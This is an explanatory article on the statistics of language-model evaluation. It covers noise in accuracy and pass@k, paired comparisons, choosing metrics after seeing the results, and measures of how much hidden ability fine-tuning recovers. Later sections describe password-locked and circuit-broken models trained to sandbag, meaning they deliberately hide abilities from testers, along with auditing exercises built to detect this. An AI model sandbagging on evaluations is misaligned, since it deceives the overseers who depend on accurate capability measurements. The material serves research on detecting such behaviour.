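On a test with 100 "yes" items and 900 "no" items, a model that labels 80% of each class correctly scores 80% on both accuracy and balanced accuracy, but the standard errors are 1.3 and 2.1 points respectively. Balanced accuracy is noisier because half of it depends on only 100 items. *Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018) gives the effective sample size for balanced accuracy as 4*q*(1 − *q*)*n*, where *q* is the share of "yes" items and *n* is the total number of items. In this example, the effective sample size is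 360 instead of 1,000.

The noisier metric can still be better at detecting a gain, because the size of the true gain also depends on the metric. Suppose fine-tuning improves the model on only one class. The table gives each gain in points, plus or minus its standard error, treating the scores before and after fine-tuning as separate measurements.

| Share correct | Gain in accuracy | Gain ÷ standard error | Gain in balanced accuracy | Gain ÷ standard error |
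|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" items rise from 80% to 92% | 1.2 ± 1.8 | 0.7 | 6.0 ± 2.6 | 2.3 |
| "No" items rise from 80% to 84% | 3.6 ± 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 ± 3.0 | 0.7 |

The first improvement is significant only under balanced accuracy, and the second only under plain accuracy.

Both formulas assume that the items are independent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

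### Comparing two models on the same items

One model may score higher than another because its test questions were easier. Giving both models the same questions removes much of this luck, since hard questions lower both scores. Suppose a base model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and the fine-tuned model gets 730 of the same 1,000.

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
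| Base model right | 670 | 30 |
| Base model wrong | 60 | 240 |

Treated as a difference between two separate scores, the gain of 3.0 points has a standard error of 2.0 points and a 95% interval from −1.0 to 7.0. A paired comparison instead takes the difference on each question, which is zero for the 910 questions where the models agree. If *b* questions change from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong,

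standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*] ÷ *n*.

The paired comparison gives a standard error of 0.94 points and an interval from 1.1 to 4.9 points, so the gain is significant. If the two models' successes were unrelated, about 219 questions would change from wrong to right and 189 from right to wrong, and pairing would not reduce the standard error. A fine-tuned model usually fails on many of the same questions as its base model, so a paired comparison is nearly always more precise. It requires the result for each question, which many papers don't publish. Yang's test for crossovers applies pairing to a whole pass@k curve.

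### One answer, many samples or a probability

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from the choice of questions from the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Averaging over many answers to each question removes only the variation in answers. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The table shows this case for a test of 1,000 true/false questions.

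| What the tester scores | Variance per question | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 0.250 | 1.6 |
| One sampled answer | 0.250 | 1.6 |
| Average of 4 samples | 0.125 | 1.1 |
| Average of 16 samples | 0.094 | 1.0 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.083 | 0.9 |

Greedy decoding gives the same answers every time, but it turns the noise from sampling answers into noise from the choice of questions. On a true/false question, the greedy answer is right whenever the model's chance of sampling the correct answer is above 50%. A test with slightly different questions would give a different score, and repeating the same test can't reduce this error.

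Combining averaging with pairing helps more than either does alone. For two models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a difference must be at least 11 points to be significant with separate scores from single answers, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Wang also compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per problem, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised it to 3.5.

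However, counting repeated attempts at the same task as separate tasks can make the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. The correct standard error for performance on tasks of that kind was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gave 2.5 points.

A continuous score, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, can be much more sensitive than either kind of average. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define a benchmark's signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores and its noise as the standard deviation over the last checkpoints of a training run, both divided by the average score. Switching to a continuous score raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of Python problems. Their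 study is about pretraining, and their signal includes every difference between models, whether or not it reflects ability. As with the Brier score, a continuous score can improve just because a model spreads its probability more evenly.

### Floors and ceilings

A score near 0% or 100% can hide a large improvement. Suppose training raises accuracy per step from 50% to 70%, and an answer requires 20 independent steps. The exact-match score rises from 0.0001% to 0.08%, so on 1,000 questions the better model would get fewer than one fully right on average. Pass@k can hide gains near 100%. If training doubles the chance of success per attempt from 30% to 60% on every problem, pass@20 rises only from 99.92% to almost exactly 100%.

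Results in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) show a floor effect on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.0%, and its makers' instruction-tuned version scored 1.3%. On the easier MATH-500, the same two models scored 3.3% and 57.5%. Some of that difference may be format gain, but almost none of it appeared on AIME.

The usual standard error formula fails when a model solves none or all of the problems. If a model solves none of 30 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But a model with a 9.5% chance of solving each problem would still fail all 30 about 5% of the time. A tester who gets such a score should try easier or harder questions, partial credit or a different *k* before concluding that training had no effect.

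### Gains on small mathematics tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much noise affects scores on the mathematics competitions that researchers use to test reasoning. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and their version of AMC 2023 has 40, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines which answers a model samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. They call these figures standard deviations, but with 30 independent problems the standard deviation can't be much above 9 points, so the figures are probably ranges.

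Changing the temperature also moved AIME scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computers moved them by up to 8. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still reports variation, with one trained model scoring between 20.4% and 23.3% on AIME 2025 in six evaluations.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models using one procedure and the best settings for each model. They averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC and three runs on larger tests. The table shows gains in points over the starting model, calculated from their scores. OpenThinker is the only model in it trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

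| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
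| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, they considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust. Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when starting from Qwen2.5 base models. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned to do well on familiar tests.

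Their conclusions depend on which noise they count. One of their figures compares average gains with the spread of single runs, which is too strict because an average of ten runs varies less than a single run. They list STILL-3 among the models with no significant improvement, but by their numbers its gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 times the standard error from repeated runs. That standard error reflects only how much scores on the same 30 problems vary between runs. STILL-3's gain of 1.7 points on AIME 2025 gives little reason to expect an improvement on new problems.

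Rerunning a test also doesn't show how much luck there was in the training itself. This doesn't matter for the claim that one particular model improved, but it does for the claim that a training method works. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, a researcher needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ Δ²

training runs of each, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, puts this at about a hundred runs for a 2-point gain, which corresponds to a σ of 5 points. A 10-point gain would need only four. Few researchers can afford a hundred runs, so small differences between methods often remain unproven. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) compares two methods with five runs of each. The average gain over all its mathematics tests was significant, but on AIME 2024 and AMC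 2023 the standard deviations were about as large as the gains.

### The noise in pass@k

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the standard pass@k estimator for a single problem. Let *h*(*c*) be the estimate after *c* successes in *n* attempts, and *p* the true chance of success. Then

variance = Σ P(*c*) × *h*(*c*)² − [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]²,

where the sum runs over every possible *c* and P(*c*) is the binomial probability of that many successes. Li and colleagues give the same formula.

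For a problem with *p* = 0.2 and ten attempts, the standard error is 12.6 points for pass@1 and 28.9 for pass@5. Suppose a test has 100 such problems and training raises *p* to 0.4 on all of them. The gain is 20 points with a standard error of 2.0 for pass@1, and 25 points with a standard error of 3.2 for pass@5. Pass@5 shows the larger gain but is less sensitive, because its gain is smaller relative to its standard error. A similar difference in noise appears in practice. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) evaluated one model 16 times on AIME 2024, with eight answers per problem each time. The standard deviation was 2.0 points for pass@1 and 5.5 for pass@8.

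In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with Bayes@N for this reason. Bayes@N initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *c* successes in *N* attempts, the estimate for a problem is (*c* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2), and the score is the average of these estimates over all problems. For a single problem, two successes in ten attempts give an estimate of 25%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. No successes in ten give 8.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so the estimate still includes uncertainty when every attempt fails.

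One study ranked 11 models using 80 attempts per problem, then tested how many attempts it took for the ranking to settle into that final order. On HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, the ranking settled after an average of 44.2 attempts with Bayes@N and 69.5 with the best version of pass@k. On BrUMO 2025, another competition, it took 27.1 and 48.5 attempts, respectively. On AIME 2025, the ranking did not settle reliably within 80 attempts, even with Bayes@N.

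However, the comparison favours Bayes@N because the final order is the Bayes@N ranking, which is always identical to the ranking by average accuracy. A model that solves few problems reliably but many occasionally should rank higher under pass@8, but this test counts that as an error. Hariri and colleagues show that average accuracy settles sooner, but not that it can replace pass@k for someone who wants to know what a model solves in eight attempts. They also object that pass@k has no exact formula for its variance, but the later derivation supplies one. Their uncertainty estimates cover only repeated attempts at the same problems, so they don't show whether a gain would hold on new ones.

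### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

A researcher who computes several metrics and reports only the best one will overstate the gain on average. Suppose training had no effect, and each of five independent metrics has a standard error of 2 points. On average, the best of the five will show a gain of 2.3 points, and at least one will show a significant improvement 12% of the time. Metrics computed from the same answers usually rise and fall together, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the average false gain falls to 1.0 point.

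More data can remove this kind of inflation but not the difference between what two metrics measure. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a study of 2,047 datasets, found that reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC by 0.016 on average, and that the effect practically vanished on datasets of 5,000 items. But the gains of 30.6 and 9.8 points Lyu obtained with two extractors would remain far apart on a test of any size. Picking the extractor with the larger gain therefore changes what is measured, in addition to exploiting luck.

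*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends stating hypotheses before the experiment, because choosing a metric after seeing which did best invalidates the significance test. Stating them first also lets readers see if the main metric has changed. If the researcher names several metrics and would claim success on any of them, the test has to be stricter. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of metrics, so with five metrics a gain must exceed 2.58 standard errors. Comparing many models creates the same problem, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows for six models on MMLU-Pro.

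*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that preregistration works only if the data don't exist yet, and anyone can run a released model before preregistering. Fine-tuning is partly protected, since nobody can test the trained model before training it. But a researcher can test the base model first, then preregister a metric on which it does badly for reasons unrelated to ability. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.1% under strict scoring and 70.7% under lenient scoring. Someone who had seen those results could preregister strict scoring and be almost sure of a large gain.

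Naming the metric early can also commit a researcher to a faulty scorer. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) handles this well. Its author chose the main measure of truthfulness before fine-tuning any model, but the outputs showed that models were stating their decisions in an equivalent form that the scorer didn't recognise. The author added a second scorer, applied it to every model, stated that it was added later and reported both sets of results.

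## How much of a hidden ability fine-tuning recovers

Usually nobody knows how much of an ability a model had before fine-tuning. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models with a hidden ability whose size they know, then testing how much of it a method brings out. A common way to report the result is

gap recovered = (elicited score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score before elicitation, and the ceiling is the best score known to be possible. Suppose a model scores 30% with an ordinary prompt (the floor), 80% when it fully uses its hidden ability (the ceiling) and 70% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has recovered 40 of the 50 points between the floor and the ceiling, or 80%.

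### Origins in weak-to-strong research

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced this fraction to study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using small models as stand-ins for the people. The floor was the score of a small model fine-tuned on correct labels, and the ceiling was the score of a much larger model fine-tuned on correct labels. The fraction is the share of the gap between them that the large model closed when it was fine-tuned on the small model's labels, mistakes included.

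On 22 yes/no language tasks, the largest model recovered a median of about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest one. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also rewarded the large model for confidence in its own predictions. On chess puzzles, models trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, models usually recovered about 10%.

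The floor is the small model's score, not the large model's score before training, so a gap recovered of zero does not mean that the large model learned nothing. The ceiling is also an uncertain measure of hidden ability, because training on correct labels can teach new abilities as well as elicit existing ones. However, Burns and colleagues found that, for the largest models, a prompt with five worked examples did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks, which suggests that the models had much of the ability before fine-tuning.

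A method can raise the ceiling as well as the elicited score. On the preference task, Burns and colleagues first trained the large model to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training. The share of the gap recovered still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, and the improvement would have looked larger against the old ceiling.

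The fraction of the gap recovered becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), one ceiling on GSM8K is 7.4%, so a one-point error in the elicited score changes the fraction by at least 13.5 percentage points. The same paper treats the fraction as invalid when the weak model beats the ceiling. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences between weak models in the fraction recovered gave no useful insight, and relied on accuracy instead.

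Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use this measure in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference task and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel then recovered 97% in five days. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the gap recovered each time, so part of the 97% may come from selection. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

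### The same recovery on different scales

Suppose a model gets each step of an answer right with probability 0.5 before elicitation and 0.8 afterwards, and the ceiling is 0.9. If steps and attempts are independent, the formulas for exact match and pass@k give the following results.

| Metric | Floor | After elicitation | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 75% |
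| Exact match, five steps | 3.1% | 32.8% | 59.0% | 53% |
| Exact match, twenty steps | 0.0001% | 1.2% | 12.2% | 9% |
| Pass@8, one step | 99.6% | 99.9997% | 99.999999% | 99.9% |
| Pass@8, five steps | 22.4% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Log-probability, five steps | −3.47 | −1.12 | −0.53 | 80% |

A paper could therefore report that elicitation recovered half of the ability or nearly all of it, depending on whether the tester allowed one attempt or eight at each five-step problem. The 99.9% for one-step answers is even less informative, because a floor of 99.6% left almost nothing to recover.

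The fraction of the gap recovered is the same for any two metrics that are linear functions of each other, such as accuracy and error rate, or balanced accuracy and Youden's *J*. The fraction changes when the relationship between two metrics is curved. For example, *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) calculates it from excess risk, the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss. If the loss is the square of the probability not assigned to the correct answer, the fraction in the one-step case is 87.5% instead of 75%.

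The distortion is small when all three scores are close together and far from 0% and 100%. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a large model's internal activations, and it reached 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels. They describe this as closing 60% of the gap. If credit were given only for five correct answers in a row, and errors were independent, the figure would be 54%.

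Some conclusions hold under every metric in the table. If all problems are equally hard, a method that reaches 0.8 per step beats one that reaches 0.7. A method that has no effect recovers 0%, and one that matches the ceiling recovers 100%. The percentages in between depend on the metric, and so does whether a method recovers "nearly all" of the ability.

The choice of metric can change which of two methods ranks higher if their successes are spread differently over the problems. Suppose the floor is a 10% chance of success on every problem and the ceiling is 90%. Method A raises the chance to 60% on every problem, and method B raises it to 90% on half of them and leaves the rest at 10%. With one attempt per problem, A recovers 62.5% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and B recovers 50%. If a problem counts as solved only when all eight attempts succeed, A recovers 4% and B still recovers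 50%.

Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. In the table, the model recovers the same amount per step on five-step and twenty-step problems, but exact match gives 53% for the five-step problems and 9% for the twenty-step ones. Someone who saw only the exact-match figures might conclude that the ability was harder to elicit on the longer problems.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models so that the size of the hidden ability would be known. They trained each model to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The hidden ability is the gap between the score without the password (the floor) and the score with it (the ceiling). They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

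The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks:

- writing programs, with 3,837 problems that GPT-4 could solve
- competition mathematics, with 12,500 problems from the MATH dataset
- explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, with 3,726 examples
- multiple-choice questions, with 15,439 from MMLU

The researchers held back a fifth of each set for testing. Their only metric was the share of problems on which the greedy answer was correct. An explanation counted as correct if a program that compares the meaning of texts rated it close enough to a reference explanation.

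On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. On MMLU, it took a few hundred demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the models came close to the ceiling on every task except the faulty programs. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the ceiling there was unusually high because they had used reinforcement learning to train the model's answers to prompts with the password, which worked better than training it to imitate the reference explanations. Fine-tuning on answers from the model that had set the ceiling almost closed the gap.

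The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but stayed below the ceiling however many answers they were trained on. A tester who had only these demonstrations, and no password, could mistake this plateau for the limit of the model's ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers instead of training on demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programs and explanations, as long as the locked model was right often enough to earn some rewards. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which rarely solved the problems.

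As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's answers, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The locked models already answered this way, so some recovery must come from training disturbing the lock, whatever the demonstrations contain. They estimate that this effect explains only a small part of their main results.

Greedy correctness can exaggerate recovery. For example, a locked model might give the correct answer a probability of 30% on every question in a true/false test. Fine-tuning raises this to 60%, and the password raises it to 90%. The greedy score is 0% for the locked model and 100% after either fine-tuning or the password, so fine-tuning recovers 100% of the gap. With sampled answers, the expected score rises from 30% to 60%, which is 50% of the gap. A model could therefore appear fully unlocked while still giving the wrong answer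 in many of its samples.

### Why MMLU needed more examples

The difference between one demonstration and a few hundred could come from the tasks or from how they were scored. Greenblatt and colleagues favour the first explanation, suggesting that a complete written answer contains more information than a multiple-choice label and is harder to memorise.

The arithmetic of long answers partly supports them. If errors at each step were independent, all-or-nothing scoring would make partial recovery look smaller on long answers than on short ones, as in the table above. The experiments found faster recovery on the long answers, so this effect can't explain the contrast. But a locked model's errors are probably not independent. It has learned two ways of answering, and once it starts an answer the better way, its own text makes it more likely to continue that way, so one demonstration may only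 need to change how the answer begins.

The greedy metric may have made progress on MMLU look slower than it was. If training raises the probability of the correct option from 10% to 40% while a wrong option stays at 45%, the model still chooses the wrong option and its score doesn't change. A few demonstrations could therefore have made the correct options much more probable without changing many of the model's answers. Measuring the probability of the correct option after each number of demonstrations would test this, but the study scored only correctness.

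Worked solutions can also carry more information than labels. A label chosen from four options carries at most two bits, while a worked solution of several hundred words can carry hundreds. *Bits That Count* (2026), which measures this information as excess description length, reports that a few bits in one example can recover much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability.

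By that standard, though, a few hundred labels seems like a lot. Suppose the weak behaviour gives the correct option a probability of 25% on every question, and the hidden behaviour gives it 60%. Each correct label then favours the hidden behaviour by 2.4 to 1, and ten labels favour it by more than 6,000 to 1, so an ideal learner that only had to choose between the two behaviours would need about ten examples. Fine-tuning may need more because the model can fit a handful of labels by memorising them. The low information in each label is therefore a good explanation of why one MMLU example achieves little, but it is probably not the only reason fine-tuning needs hundreds.

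### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used locked models to compare fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering. Prompting and steering leave the weights unchanged, though steering alters the model's internal activations while it runs. Besides ordinary password-locked models, they built a more resistant kind with circuit-breaking, which trains both the internal activations and the answers to differ when the password is missing.

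On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the actual ability of both kinds of model, but steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning revealed the circuit-broken model's hidden ability. Combining methods appeared to help, but Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever a tester has the access to do it.

The ranking of the methods within each task is more reliable than the contrast between multiple choice and programming. If a test credits only fully working programs, prompting could improve many parts of a program and still score zero, while a similar improvement on a multiple-choice test would raise the score. Partial credit for the programs would help distinguish a method that did nothing from one that improved the programs but didn't make them fully work.

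Testers outside such experiments don't have the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which also studies both kinds of locked model, notes that anyone who had it would not need elicitation. Its method instead uses the model's behaviour when the tester writes the first words of the answer, which restores part of the ability. Because this doesn't reveal the model's full ability, a tester without the password can report a gain but not a trustworthy value for the gap recovered.

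### Recovering the gap with a few parameters

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how few parameters need to be trained to bring out a latent capability, which is an ability that a model has but does not show under the ordinary prompt. They trained a small, randomly chosen set of parameters and kept the rest fixed. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. As the number of trained parameters grew, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They report the same pattern across task formats, subjects, and model sizes and families.

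A hundred parameters can't store much knowledge of a subject, so this is good evidence that much of the gap is not new knowledge. The exact fractions are less informative because they depend on the metric. If per-step accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.7 with a ceiling of 0.9, fine-tuning would have recovered half of the gap in per-step accuracy, but exact match on five-step answers would show 24% recovered and pass@8 on one-step answers would show 98%. Changing the metric would also change the shape of the curve and the number of parameters at which it passes 50%.

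The ceiling also differs from the one in a password-locked model because it is set by full fine-tuning, which may teach the model something new. If it does, recovering 95% of the gap does not mean recovering 95% of a latent capability. The floor is set by a pretrained model, which may be able to answer correctly but not put the answer in the position that is scored.

In Chang and colleagues' results on GSM8K, rewording the prompt recovered 67% of the gap between their Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after training when scoring was strict, but none of it when scoring was lenient. If changing a handful of parameters had the same effect as rewording the prompt, it would also appear to recover most of an ability under strict scoring while changing only the position of the answer. Reporting the fraction recovered under each scoring method would rule this out.

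### Recovering more than 100%

A model given its password does not always reach its best possible score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team built five models and trained two of them to sandbag (conceal an ability during a test) unless given a password. Another team tried to identify those two. The researchers also tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the original model they made both from, so the ceiling could be either its score or a sandbagging model's score with the password. The table shows how a gain of 10 points would appear against each.

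| Model and test | Locked | With password | Original model | 10 points as a share of the gap to the password score | 10 points as a share of the gap to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 75% | 90% | 89% | 67% | 71% |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF (computer security) | 31% | 58% | 56% | 37% | 40% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 37% | 45% | 49% | 125% | 83% |
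| Oak, Intercode CTF (computer security) | 28% | 41% | 56% | 77% | 36% |

The choice of ceiling hardly changes the fraction of the ability recovered for Cedar on the first two tests, but it more than halves the fraction for Oak. The locking process had evidently damaged Oak, because even with the password it scored 15 points below the original model.

Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a single correct demonstration of each test. This raised Oak's score on Intercode CTF by about 35 points, to roughly 63%. The increase is about 270% of the gap between Oak's starting score and its password score, and 125% of the gap between its starting score and the original model's score. Cedar also finished above its password score on every test where the researchers trained it this way.

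A fraction above 100% shows that the ceiling was too low, but not why. The demonstration may have taught the model something, or brought out an ability that the original model also did not show under the standard prompt. The researchers kept the stage of training with the largest improvement on the test, which probably raised the result. With one attempt at each of the 78 challenges, a score of 63% would have a standard error of 5.5 percentage points.

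Models with no hidden ability also gained. One demonstration raised the GPQA Diamond score of Baobab, an unlocked model, by 10 points. On a tic-tac-toe test, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always responded in the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. The gap-recovered formula would count this new and very narrow skill in full. A large gain from a single example therefore doesn't prove that a model had a hidden ability.

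### Whether other hidden abilities are as easy to recover

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons, such as because of goals that emerged in training or because of reasoning during the test. Greenblatt and colleagues had already cautioned that, because they trained their models to do each task well before locking them, the good behaviour was probably easier to recover than an ability that no one had trained for directly.

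One experiment suggests that a hidden ability is harder to recover when the model has had the lock from the start of training. Researchers trained small models to apply simple functions to strings of digits. Some learned the task first and were locked by later fine-tuning, while others were trained with the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level of recovery, though the number was still small. The circuit-broken models in *The Elicitation Game* also resisted methods that worked on ordinary locked models.

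All of these locks were deliberate, and the models in the digit experiment had only 18 million parameters. The results therefore don't show how many demonstrations it would take to recover an ability that is hidden in a large model for some other reason. Such a model might still have the ability even if one demonstration, or a few hundred, failed to raise its score.

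## Whether a gain shows an ability that was already there

Researchers who build a password-locked model know what it can do because they hid the ability themselves, but nobody knows this about an ordinary model. Suppose two models each get 10% of a test right and, after the same fine-tuning, each get 70% right. Fine-tuning elicited an ability in the first model, which could already solve the problems but rarely did so under the test's prompt, and taught the second to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Both gain 60 points, and a different metric won't distinguish them if their answers look alike before and after fine-tuning.

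A model's starting score doesn't show how much it can gain from training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints (saved versions) of the language model OLMo that both scored 3.5% on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. They gave both the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. The second checkpoint may have had a hidden ability to do arithmetic, or it may only have been more ready to learn.

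Researchers need more than a before-and-after comparison to tell whether fine-tuning taught a model an ability or elicited one it already had. They have also given every model the same preparation, checked which questions a model can get right in many attempts, trained models with rewards that carry no information about the answers, and measured how much information the training supplied.

### The same preparation for every model

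In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 53 models that had only been pretrained. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They suspected that the newer models had seen more material resembling the tests, such as question-and-answer exercises. Training on such material isn't cheating, since it need not include the test questions. The researchers compare it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not ban and other athletes took up.

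Their remedy, now known as train-before-test, is to fine-tune every model on the same task-specific data before comparing scores. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K, and neither difference was significant.

For MMLU, a second experiment suggests that the older models already had the knowledge and were mostly worse at answering lettered questions. MMLU normally lists the options and asks for a letter. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of the full answers without listing the options, the newer models' lead was only 0.8 points before any fine-tuning. They also did the reverse with two tests that don't normally list the options. Rewriting these as lettered questions raised the newer models' lead from 0.1 to 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and from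 1.2 to 11.4 on HellaSwag.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because 600,000 worked problems could teach a model a lot of arithmetic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked their method by fine-tuning a random half of the older models, which gave that half a lead of 9.2 points on MMLU and 19.4 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning all of the models then cut these leads to 0.5 and 1.6 points. The check shows that the method removes a head start, but not whether the first round of training elicited an ability or taught one, because training all of the models could close the gap in either case.

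Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 tests. They measured how well the tests agreed on the ranking of the models using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, two tests agreed on the order of about 76% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 88% after, on average.

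Zhang and colleagues say the method measures a model's *potential*. Part of this potential evidently exists before the fine-tuning, because models that were better at predicting ordinary text beforehand tended to rank higher afterwards (the average tau was 0.78 for models fresh from pretraining). But potential also includes how well a model learns from the fine-tuning, so a high ranking doesn't show that the ability was already there.

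### Preparing models on the test questions

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, prepare a model with far less outside information. The model first trains by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer. It then trains on the test questions without the answer key, and is rewarded for giving the most common answer among its own 32 samples. The final score is the average accuracy over 32 samples, which estimates pass@1.

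In published results, the fine-tuned variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B score an average of 27.07 points higher than their base model. After Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in this way, the difference almost disappeared. They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that imitating a stronger model can add abilities.

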